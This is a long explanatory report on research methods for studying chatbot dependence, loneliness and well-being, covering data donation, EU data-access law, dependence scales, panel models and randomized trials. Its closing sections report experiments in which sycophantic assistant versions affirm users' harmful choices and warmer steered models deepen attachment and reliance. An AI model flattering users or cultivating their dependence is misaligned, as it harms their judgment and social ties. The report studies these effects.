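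Full histories let the researchers judge each reply against what the user had told ChatGPT in earlier conversations. With that context, about one in four health conversations that had seemed safe looked unsafe for that user. But the panel does not represent the four countries. The researchers recruited paid volunteers through a crowdsourcing site and set no quotas for age, education or rural residence. Only 36 Indian donors and 21 Pakistani donors were over 35.

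A donated history also leaves out much of what produced the replies. The files that Karnam and colleagues describe don't include the hidden system prompt, the reason the software chose a particular model, or whether the account was part of a company experiment. Suppose the assistant's replies to a user become warmer in March. Her file may show the same model name throughout, but it wouldn't show that OpenAI had put her in a test of a friendlier prompt. If replies to many donors changed on the same day, an update would be a likely explanation, but an experiment on a few accounts would be much harder to recognize.

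Donors can consent only for themselves. A person asking for advice may describe her sister's illness or a colleague's affair, though neither the sister nor the colleague has agreed to be studied. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had a program remove names, email addresses and similar details on the donor's own computer before the upload. This reduces the risk, but people in a small town might still recognize "the only pharmacist here". Researchers can also expose the text again when they analyze it. Karnam and colleagues labeled the conversations with GPT-4o, which sent the text to OpenAI, a company that had already held it. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a Google model to judge the safety of replies. Running a model on the researchers' own servers would avoid sending the text to another company.

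### Who agrees to donate

Most people who could donate their chats don't. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, researchers wanted to link people's ChatGPT histories to records of the paid online studies they had completed.

| Stage | People | Share of those eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Met the requirements of the first study | 2,884 | 100% |
| Completed it and donated their ChatGPT history | 767 | 27% |
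| Later uploaded their record of paid studies | 425 | 15% |
| Had records that the researchers could use | 408 | 14% |

The researchers compared the 425 people who returned with the 342 who did not. The two groups used ChatGPT about equally often and were similar in age, gender and country. This suggests that the second request did little to skew the sample, but most of the loss happened at the first, and the comparison doesn't cover the 2,117 people who never donated a history. Those people may have had more to hide, less free time or less trust in researchers.

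In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. Of the 1,131 people who completed the survey, 237 (21%) also donated chats, for a bonus of $20. Because everyone had answered the survey, the researchers could compare donors with non-donors at the first request.

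Donors had typically used the service for longer than non-donors and were more willing to confide in chatbots. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate. With the other measured traits held constant, each additional unit of well-being lowered the odds of donating by about 17%. The donated chats therefore overrepresent unhappy people who confide a lot, and a simple count would exaggerate how common their conversations are among all users. Zhang and colleagues also describe donors as more intensive users, but their regression shows the opposite, so it is unclear whether heavy users are over- or underrepresented.

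### Correcting for missing donors

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this bias with a Heckman selection model, which estimates who donates and what predicts well-being together. It has two equations:

a person donates if Zγ + u > 0

well-being = Xβ + e

Z and X are the measured traits in each equation, and γ and β are their estimated weights. The terms u and e stand for everything the researchers did not measure. If an unmeasured trait such as distress makes people both more likely to donate and less happy, u and e are correlated, and an ordinary analysis of donors will be biased. The model corrects for this by adding a term to the expected well-being of donors:

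Xβ + ρσ × φ(Zγ) / Φ(Zγ)

Here ρ is the correlation between u and e, σ is the standard deviation of e, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at Zγ, and Φ is the area under the curve up to that point. The ratio φ/Φ is larger for unlikely donors. It is 0.80 for someone whose measured traits imply a 50% chance of donating and 1.37 for someone with a 21% chance. The reasoning is that an unlikely donor must have had a strong unmeasured reason to donate, so her adjustment is larger.

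The correction works only if the unmeasured influences follow a joint normal distribution and are unrelated to the measured traits. Researchers also want at least one trait that affects donation but has no direct effect on well-being. Without one, the model can separate the effect of selection into donation from the traits' direct effects on well-being only through the curved shape of φ/Φ, and a small departure from normality can distort the result.

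Zhang and colleagues' correction for who donated conversations used length of use, gender, age and relationship status, but all of these also appear in their main model of well-being. It left out willingness to confide, although this strongly predicted donation and may also affect how people use chatbots. The correction is therefore weak evidence that the donors' results apply to everyone. It also can't restore the conversations participants chose not to share or any sensitive passages they deleted.

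A future study could supply the missing variable by randomly offering people either $10 or $40 for their chats. The larger offer should attract more donors, but it would be unlikely to affect their well-being over the previous year.

### What European law now requires

A legal right to access the data could cover people who would never volunteer. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine". OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing risks to elections and to users' mental well-being (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first standalone AI service placed under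 the Commission's direct supervision in this way (Brandstätter and Tar, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook*). Claude and the Gemini app had not been designated at that point.

*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains the two kinds of data access that Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers. One of them, under Article 40(12), lets researchers, including those at nonprofits, obtain data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface without being vetted by a regulator. This access is valuable for studying a platform full of public posts but much less so for studying an assistant, where most conversations are private.

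Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act is more promising because it lets vetted researchers request data to study systemic risks or to assess whether a company's measures against them are adequate. A delegated act, which supplements the law, opened this route to platforms' internal data, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025). Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks their application and sends the company a reasoned request. The regulator also decides how the researchers will receive the data, and must consider personal data, trade secrets and the security of the service, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025).

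Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán is the national regulator for ChatGPT. Researchers who want personal data must show that they comply with the GDPR, according to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. If their work is likely to create a high risk to people's rights, they must also assess that risk in advance. A request for private conversations about suicide would almost certainly require this assessment.

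It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT these rights cover. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of the search function in the EU, but Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that these are only some of ChatGPT's users. If a user asks about reactor safety and ChatGPT searches for recent reports, the exchange falls within the designated service, but it may fall outside if she asks whether her sister owes her an apology and ChatGPT answers without searching.

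Vermeulen and Lemoine see an argument for including such chats, since the DSA requires a company to assess risks from "related systems". In its announcement, the Commission also claims power to investigate related systems where applicable. But it designated Snapchat for its social networking features and not for its messaging, which suggests that a designation does not have to cover a whole app. In its response, quoted in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, OpenAI referred specifically to "ChatGPT search". Researchers' first applications for data to study dependence will probably test whether such chats are covered.

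Researchers are more likely to obtain data if their request is specific. Meßmer and Degeling recommend breaking a broad risk into scenarios that each name an affected group, a harm and the part of the system involved. For example, a team could study whether stored memory increases late-night use among young adults who have mentioned loneliness. It could request usage times and memory settings without asking for every conversation. It could also request the results of any memory experiments OpenAI had already run, which would be better evidence of cause than any collection of chats.

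The DSA also requires independent audits of designated services. Meßmer and Degeling warned in 2023 that, without clear guidance, these audits could become "audit-washing", with companies using them to legitimize what they were already doing. Researchers with their own access to data could check an auditor's conclusions.

The United States has no comparable federal right for researchers. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators from both parties proposed in 2022 and 2023, would have required large social media companies to share data with approved researchers, but it did not become law. Courts can order companies to hand over data for a lawsuit. In November 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to The New York Times and other publishers that were suing it over copyright, despite OpenAI's objection that almost all of them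 were irrelevant to the case. Lawyers may use such records only for the lawsuit, so the order did not open them to independent research.

### Privacy and the researchers' replies

Companies' privacy objections can be valid even though companies also have an interest in avoiding scrutiny. People tell assistants things they have told nobody else, and a researcher's server can leak. Removing names is less effective for a long history than for a single chat, because a job, an illness and a hometown may together identify someone even if each detail is common. Linking one person's conversations over many months makes the records useful for studying long-run influence, but it also makes them harder to anonymize.

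One reply is to have researchers work where the data is held. Under the delegated act, a regulator can require a secure processing environment, a physical or virtual workspace with safeguards for the data. Researchers might be able to run analyses there and take out tables of results, but not copy conversations. They could still read difficult cases, which matters when classifiers make as many mistakes as those described in the previous section.

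A more restrictive option is for the company to run an outside researcher's analysis on its own servers and return only totals. For example, to separate the effect of long use from that of a new model, a researcher needs only the share of flagged conversations for each joining date and model version, which the company could calculate without showing anyone a message. With similar totals for all users, researchers could also see how donors differ from other users in age, length of use and activity, and give more weight to the types of people who rarely donate.

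Having the company run the analysis itself protects users better than giving researchers the data, but it requires more trust in the company, which might leave out some accounts or run the analysis incorrectly. Researchers could test for mistakes by asking the company to include artificial conversations whose correct labels only the researchers know. This test wouldn't reveal whether real accounts were missing, so a regulator or independent inspector would need to check the list of accounts against the company's internal records.

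Totals can also hide the people who most need attention. Data holders often suppress results for very small groups to prevent identification. A rule that suppressed results for groups of fewer than 20 people could hide a cluster of 12 users who became delusional after the same update. An inspector allowed to examine such groups inside the secure environment could investigate them without publishing identifying details.

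## Whether use causes dependence or dependence causes use

An inspector with access to every account might find that heavy users are more dependent than light users and still not know why. Heavy use may create dependence, or people who are already lonely or anxious may turn to an assistant more often, or both. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a sound measure of dependence and repeated measurements of the same people.

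### What dependence scales ask

Several scales adapt questionnaires about older technologies. The five-item AI Dependence Scale in *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* adapts a smartphone addiction scale. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drew on theories of problematic internet use and on interviews with students. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) adapted the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which follows the criteria for behavioral addictions. The AIDep-22 scale in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* also covers schoolwork. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes a scale for attachment.

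| Scale | Items | What the items ask about | How harmless use could raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dependence Scale | 5 | Failed attempts to cut down, distress without AI, excessive use, over-reliance | A frequent user may feel she relies on AI too much without suffering for it |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 | Constant thoughts about ChatGPT, lost sleep, procrastination, hiding use, relief from anxiety | Spending more and more time counts, whatever the reason |
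| Conversational AI Dependence Scale | 20 | Loss of control, withdrawal, changing one's mood, negative impacts | Seeking comfort may count even if it helps |
| AIDep-22 | 22 | Emotional, functional and cognitive dependence, loss of control | Handing over tasks that AI does better counts |
| AI Attachment Scale | 15 | Closeness, AI in place of human contact, moral regard for AI | A person can feel close to an assistant and live well |

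Items about lost sleep or failed attempts to cut down come closest to measuring harm, but a person's total score can rise without either problem. A student who lets an assistant do most of her coursework because it is faster will score high on AIDep-22's functional items, though she may be losing skills or spending the saved time on harder work. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* similarly warns that some scales may confuse emotional with functional dependence.

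The scoring can also mislead. The AI Dependence Scale has five items, each scored from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 4 ("strongly agree"), so totals run from 5 to 20. A person who moves from strong to ordinary disagreement on every item doubles her score from 5 to 10 while still denying every symptom.

Developers often defend a scale by its internal consistency, which is high when people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* reports values of 0.87 to 0.92 for widely used scales, close to the maximum of 1. But consistency would also be high if the items all measured enthusiasm for AI. The same review finds that the scales measure overlapping but different things, and that researchers need more evidence on whether the scales detect change over time.

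Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a valid idea. As Suh and colleagues summarize the criticism, researchers shouldn't treat intensive use as a disorder without clear evidence of lost control, distress and impaired daily life. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a newer review, in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. The review concluded that people form meaningful connections, but that the studies don't establish true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. Addiction to chatbots could still exist, since the review assessed only the evidence in those 12 studies.

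Larger reviews also find the evidence thin. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, picked out 22 empirical reports from a larger literature and rated 16 as weaker evidence and six as moderate. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* shows how loosely researchers use the word "dependence". One study in that review bases its concept of dependence on a theory of romantic love, made up of intimacy, passion and commitment to ChatGPT, while another links reliance on AI to technical savviness.

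### What users mean by dependence

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 what AI dependence meant to them. All used a chatbot at least weekly. Seventy-four (26%) agreed that they were dependent on one, but these 74 did not score as dependent on existing scales.

Participants' own descriptions suggest why. They saw dependence as a combination of constant use, a wish for efficiency and handing tasks over, and they worried about losing abilities and then confidence. Those who called themselves dependent used chatbots considerably more often than the others, with a median of 5 against 3 on a seven-point scale. But they tended to disagree that they used chatbots to manage their feelings, with a median answer of 2 out of 5. A scale modeled on addiction, with questions about mood and withdrawal, would miss much of what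 worried participants.

The scales may still be right despite the mismatch. Self-described dependence correlated at 0.53 with frequency of use, so some participants may have called themselves dependent when they meant only that they used the assistant a lot. Researchers could check by having participants do a familiar task without help, such as writing a difficult email, and repeat it a year later. Someone who has lost the ability should do worse the second time, while someone who merely prefers help should do about as well as before.

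Frequency and dependence can also relate differently to loneliness. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* covers 168 people who used AI for companionship. Each additional point of emotional dependence was associated with about 0.75 more points of loneliness, but frequency of use had no clear association with loneliness. An audit that recorded only minutes of use would have missed this pattern. Because the study compared different people, it can't show whether the dependence or the loneliness came first.

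### Two panels that followed people for a year

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Each survey asked how often people had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, such as for company or advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 979 of the 2,149 participants (46%) completed all four surveys and 466 completed three. The other 704 completed only one or two.

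Folk and Dunn found associations in both directions. People who felt more isolated at one survey tended to report more social chatbot use at the next, and people whose use increased tended to feel more isolated four months later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, they found that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

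In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn attributes the difference to the stability of the two measures, saying that chatbot use is more likely to affect how isolated people feel than their more settled self-image. That is plausible, but the study measured isolation with a single question, and one answer can fluctuate for many reasons. Folk and Dunn also describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is stronger, because that result appeared with both measures.

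Suh and colleagues followed a smaller group for longer. Of 149 people who had completed a five-week experiment on social and emotional AI use in the summer of 2024, 114 (77%) answered another survey in August 2025. On the scale from 5 to 20, average dependence rose from 6.01 before the experiment to 6.33 just after it and 6.87 a year later. The first rise was small enough to be due to chance, but the second was not. By the end, 41% of the participants scored higher than they had at the start.

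An average of 6.87 is still close to the minimum and amounts to disagreement with every item. Only two parts of the scale, excessive use and over-reliance, clearly rose in the final year, and the spread of AI into ordinary work may partly explain the rise. The study also had no comparison group without AI. The earlier experiment had asked some participants to use AI for emotional support, but its groups did not differ significantly in dependence a year later.

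The researchers' main outcome was "problematic use", meaning use that is hard to control and interferes with life. People with stronger motives for using AI in August 2024 reported more of it a year later, whether they were looking for company, escape, entertainment or practical help. For each standard deviation of overall motivation, problematic use was about 0.37 points higher on a scale from 1 to 5. Only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint, so the study provides little evidence about severe problems.

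Suh and colleagues also found that using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for about 60% of the link between motivation and problematic use, compared with 18% for frequency of use. However, they measured this emotional use in the same survey as problematic use, so either could have come first. The two questionnaires also overlapped, since one problematic-use item asks about turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, but the pattern held when the researchers removed that item.

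They measured problematic use only once, so they could not test whether earlier problems had strengthened people's motives. However, their data include loneliness at two dates. Loneliness in June 2024 was almost uncorrelated with problematic use 14 months later (0.03), but loneliness at the final survey was correlated with it (0.29). This fits poorly with the idea that lonely people are more likely to develop problems later, though with only 114 people, the true value of the first correlation could be as high as about 0.2.

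### How a panel separates the two directions

Researchers usually test the directions with a cross-lagged model, a pair of equations in which each variable predicts the other at the next survey. The equation for the effect of use on dependence is:

y_it = a·y_i,t−1 + b·x_i,t−1 + u_i + e_it

Here y_it is person i's dependence score at survey t, and x_i,t−1 is how much she used the assistant at the previous survey. The number a is how strongly her previous score carries over to the current one, and b is the change in her score associated with one more unit of earlier use, such as a minute a day. The term u_i is her stable tendency to score high or low, perhaps because she is shy or lives alone, and e_it is everything else that affects her score at that survey. Swapping x and y gives the second equation, which tests whether dependence predicts later use.

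Leaving out u_i can produce an effect where none exists. Suppose lonely people use an assistant for 60 minutes a day and score 10 for dependence, while others use it for 20 minutes and score 6. Nobody's use or score changes from one survey to the next. Comparing the two groups gives:

(10 − 6) / (60 − 20) = 0.1 points per minute

The change within each person is zero, and loneliness may explain the whole 4-point gap between people. A researcher might still wrongly conclude that using the assistant for 40 minutes less would lower a lonely person's score by 4 points.

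Using minutes from an earlier survey doesn't solve the problem, and neither does adjusting for the earlier score. If scores vary by chance around 10 and 6, the equation without u_i still gives b = 0.1. In this example, minutes of use identify the lonely people perfectly and a single score does so only roughly, so b reflects a difference that loneliness, not use, produced.

One remedy is to subtract each person's equation for the previous survey from the present one:

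y_it − y_i,t−1 = a·(y_i,t−1 − y_i,t−2) + b·(x_i,t−1 − x_i,t−2) + (e_it − e_i,t−1)

The term u_i disappears because it is the same at every survey. In the example, all the changes are zero, so the false effect disappears too. But if nobody's use changes, we cannot estimate what a change in use would do. If some of the 20-minute users received a free subscription, started using the assistant for 60 minutes and still scored 6 at the next survey, that would be evidence that the extra 40 minutes had no effect. If their scores rose to 10, that would support an effect of 0.1 points per minute.

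The subtraction needs at least three surveys and creates a problem, because the chance variation e_i,t−1 now affects both sides of the equation. Many researchers therefore use a random-intercept cross-lagged panel model. It estimates each person's usual level, then tests whether using an assistant more than usual at one survey predicts a higher score than usual at the next. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied this model to 1,923 Dutch people aged 55 and over, surveyed four times between 2011 and 2022. Greater social use of the internet predicted slightly less loneliness later, and loneliness did not predict later internet use. Both results differ from Folk and Dunn's, perhaps because internet use puts people in touch with other people, or because the Dutch surveys were years apart.

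If two years of heavy use had already made someone permanently more dependent before the first survey, removing u_i would remove that harm from the estimate along with her stable traits. Nyhan and colleagues faced the same difficulty with people who had used Facebook for years before their experiment.

### Reading the evidence on direction

The model helps show how much weight each finding deserves. In Suh and colleagues' study, people's motivation before the experiment correlated at 0.73 with the same measure 14 months later. A trait that stable may be part of u_i, or may correlate with other stable traits that make use hard to control. It can still serve as an early warning even if it is not a cause. Folk and Dunn report increases in both use and isolation. Stable traits cannot explain these results if each increase is measured against the person's own usual level, but they could if the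 analysis adjusted only for the person's previous answer.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* used three surveys. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about social situations, which predicted more loneliness. The researchers tried the random-intercept model, but it did not converge, meaning the software could not find a stable set of estimates. They relied on a version that does not separate stable differences between students from changes within each student, so students who are generally anxious and drawn to chatbots could have produced part of the pattern.

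*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that, in a study of Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* adds that the wish for escape or company partly explained the link. This supports the view that heavy use is mostly a symptom of poor mental health, at least for this outcome and age group. By contrast, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found a positive link between loneliness and chatbot use in both directions.

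Even in a randomized trial, participants may choose how much they use an assistant. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* criticizes an analysis from OpenAI's trial with MIT, in which people who used ChatGPT more also ended up lonelier. In its example, a participant called Jonny starts at 32, the top of the loneliness scale, and improves to 22. He would probably still be lonelier than most people at the end, and if he also talked to ChatGPT a lot, his use might appear harmful.

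The original analysis adjusted for starting scores, which should remove much of this problem but not all of it if those scores were imprecise. The critique recommends analyzing each person's change instead. That has its own weakness, because unusually high starting scores tend to fall anyway.

### What stable differences leave out

A panel that removes stable differences between people is still vulnerable to confounders that change over time. Suppose a woman loses her job in February. She has more free time, so she talks to an assistant more in March. Her loneliness grows slowly and peaks in July, when she has lost touch with her colleagues. Surveys in March and July would show that heavier use came before greater loneliness, although losing her job caused both.

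Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as moving house, becoming a parent or ending a relationship. According to Hedrih, people who had been through a breakup tended to feel less connected four months later, but they did not use chatbots more. Breakups are therefore unlikely to explain the link between chatbot use and feeling less connected. The survey could not list every event, though, and one it left out, such as a friend's gradual withdrawal, may matter as much as a house move.

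People who leave a panel can distort its results in either direction. The 35 people who did not return to the study by Suh and colleagues were younger and more impulsive than those who did, and 74% of them had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who stayed. They had similar dependence scores when researchers last measured them, but nobody knows what happened to them afterwards. Among the 114 who stayed, dependence rose by 0.54 points in the final year. If the other 35 did not change at all, the average rise for everyone was 0.41. If they rose by 3 points each, it was 1.12:

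(114 × 0.54 + 35 × 3) / 149 ≈ 1.12

Answering the same questions repeatedly can change people. Someone who reports every four months how isolated she feels may start to notice her isolation more, or decide to call her friends. Researchers can check for this by also giving the final survey to new participants. If the new participants resemble the original group in age, health and use of assistants but answer differently, the earlier surveys may have influenced the original group.

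The meaning of a question may also shift over time. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects* measured employees' dependence partly by asking whether they relied on AI too much. An employee who used it for every report might have agreed in 2024 but disagreed in 2026, after all her colleagues had started doing the same. Her score would fall although her behavior had not changed. Scores could also rise without a change in behavior if people became warier of AI, but in the study by Suh and colleagues, negative attitudes fell while dependence rose. Questions about specific events, such as how many nights someone stayed up late talking to an assistant, should keep their meaning better than questions about "too much" use.

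### Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, an event outside users' control, such as a server failure, changes what they can use, and researchers compare people it affected with people it did not. This can address reverse causation, because a user's loneliness does not cause the server failure. It works only if the event is also unrelated to other influences on the outcome.

Suppose ChatGPT is unavailable for an evening. Researchers who already survey people daily could check whether its regular users felt worse or called friends more than usual, and compare them with users of an assistant that kept working. They would have to assume that both groups would otherwise have had similar evenings. If the service failed because thousands of students overloaded it before an exam, researchers could mistake stress about the exam for distress about the outage. The comparison would also understate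 the effect if many users switched to another assistant. At best, an outage can show how hard people find it to go without an assistant for a few hours.

When the company behind the companion app Replika removed its erotic role play, some users reacted with grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* describes an exploratory study of their posts on Reddit and likens the reactions to withdrawal. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* on another study, in which some users grieved after an AI companion's personality changed. The timing makes it likely that the changes caused the distress. But users choose whether to post on forums, so their posts can't establish how common such reactions are.

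Grief does not prove dependence either. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* points out that distress may be an expected response when a source of support suddenly disappears. People may also grieve when a trusted therapist retires. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes the stricter test of whether difficulty adapting to the loss of one particular AI relationship predicts lasting distress or trouble in daily life beyond what general dependence on AI predicts.

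To measure the effect of such a change, researchers would need surveys of the app's users and of users of a similar, unchanged app, taken before and after the change. They would have to assume that the two groups' scores would have moved in parallel without it. Even a good estimate would describe the effect of losing a feature, which, as with X's algorithm, may not be the reverse of the effect of gaining it.

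A gradual release of a new feature can show what happens when people gain it. Suppose a company introduces memory in Ireland in April and in Portugal in July, and researchers measure average dependence in both countries in March and June:

| Country | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, memory from April | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Portugal, no memory yet | 6.0 | 6.4 |

effect of the release = (6.8 − 6.2) − (6.4 − 6.0) = 0.2 points

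If only half of Irish users leave memory on, the effect on those users is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 points, provided the release affected no one else. Researchers must also assume that dependence would have risen equally in both countries without memory. That assumption would be wrong if the company had chosen Ireland first because its users were already becoming more attached, or if it had introduced a warmer voice there in the same month. Surveys from the previous year could show whether dependence had been changing at the same rate in both countries, but they could not rule out a new difference in April. A release across 40 regions would be more convincing than one across two, because a local event in any one region would matter less. If the company also chose the order of the regions at random, the release would be a randomized trial.

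## What happens when use is assigned or taken away

Researchers can randomize the use of an assistant without a company's help by paying people to talk to one every day or paying regular users to give it up. People assigned to warmer or more flattering assistants have become more attached to them or more inclined to ask them for advice, but their well-being has not improved. In a trial that took assistants away from regular users for two weeks, loneliness fell slightly.

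### Which comparisons are random

In a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 participants to type to ChatGPT, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more engaging one. They also randomly assigned participants to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. According to the revised version of the paper, these assignments had no significant effects on outcomes such as loneliness and emotional dependence. People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, including greater loneliness.

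The trial assigned participants to groups at random, but participants chose how long to talk. To learn what longer use does, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to five minutes a day and others to thirty. Participants in this trial averaged about five minutes, so the results may not apply to someone who talks to an assistant for hours.

Adjusting for time spent can bias the randomized comparison. Phang and colleagues, who reported on the same trial, found that voice was associated with better well-being after they adjusted for how long people had used ChatGPT. But the version people are assigned may affect how long they talk. In the invented example below, voice has no effect on anyone's well-being but leads contented people to talk for longer.

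| | Text group | Voice group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 distressed people, well-being 4 | Talk for 10 minutes | Talk for 10 minutes |
| 100 contented people, well-being 8 | Talk for 2 minutes | Talk for 10 minutes |
| Average well-being, everyone | 6 | 6 |
| Average well-being, people who talk for 10 minutes | 4 | 6 |

Comparing everyone in the voice and text groups correctly gives a difference of zero in well-being. If we compare only people who talked for the same time, voice appears to raise well-being by 2 points, because the ten-minute talkers in the text group are all distressed.

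Everyone in the trial by Fang and colleagues used ChatGPT, so it cannot show how using ChatGPT compares with not using it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a group without a chatbot. It assigned 183 people either to chat with the companion app Replika or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14, by almost half a point on a five-point scale, but not on day 21. The researchers compared several outcomes at several dates, so chance may explain the temporary difference. With about 78 people per group at the end, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or larger.

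beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* describes a preregistered trial in which people had repeated contact with either a highly supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen peer. Contact with the peer reduced loneliness more. That is a reason to prefer human company where it is available, but it does not show that the chatbot made anyone lonelier.

### Warmer and more flattering assistants

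Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly an assistant tried to form a relationship with its user. They made five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behavior in a chosen direction. The versions ranged from a warm one that expressed feelings and interest in the user to a cold one that was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could draw on their earlier chats.

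The table compares people who had the two warmer versions with people who had the two colder ones.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
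| Social health, including loneliness | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The ranges in the last two rows are narrow enough to rule out all but small effects of warmth on health over a month. Warmth had a much clearer effect on how people felt about the assistant. People who discussed personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance, while warmth raised reliance by 2.7 points. Reliance included acting on the assistant's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions.

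Attachment and future demand peaked at a moderate level of warmth and were lower at the warmest setting. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models that companies released from 2023 to 2025, and estimated that the typical 2025 model was fairly close to that moderate level.

The appeal of warmth also faded. People found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of the week's conversations increased, and did so faster with the warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this pattern to the early stages of dependence, in which people want something more while liking it less. They found it in 23% of participants, and estimate that for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, one more would show it.

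That estimate comes from randomized groups, but the researchers measured less than the word "dependency" implies. A person fits the pattern if her sadness rises over the month and her liking falls, even if she can stop whenever she wants and the assistant does not interfere with her life. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access to the assistant, and some sadness is ordinary at the end of a month of daily conversations.

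Participants could also choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the assistant, and 44% did. This is better evidence of attachment than a questionnaire answer, because the person has to give up time. But the warmer and colder versions did not differ significantly overall.

To separate the effect of repeated conversations from that of a single one, Kirk and colleagues recruited another 1,506 people who talked to the assistant once and answered questions a month later. Those with a month of conversations had twice the odds of saying goodbye. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, and people who sign up for a month of daily conversations may already be more interested in AI.

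The same weakness affects one of the study's more worrying results. People randomly assigned to discuss personal matters had slightly worse emotional health afterward than those assigned to discuss politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Either personal conversations did some harm or political ones did some good. The researchers favor the second explanation because only the political group did better than people who had talked to the assistant once, but that comparison was not randomized.

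*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* tested flattery instead of warmth. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had no assigned AI or discussed personal problems in 12 sessions with one of three versions of GPT-4o, which affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. The researchers chose topics where flattery could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

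At the end of each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from the assistant and from close friends and family. People still preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale in the flattery group than in the neutral group (d = 0.19). This difference appeared early and persisted. The flattery group was also slightly less satisfied with its social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), though it spent no less time with other people. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory outcome, so the result needs to be replicated. They found no significant effect of flattery on intellectual humility, on how well people felt others understood them, or on emotional well-being.

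These effects are differences from a neutral assistant, so they measure the effect of flattery rather than the effect of using AI at all. The group without AI was also less comparable because it had no task between the first and last surveys, while everyone else spent 12 sessions thinking about personal problems.

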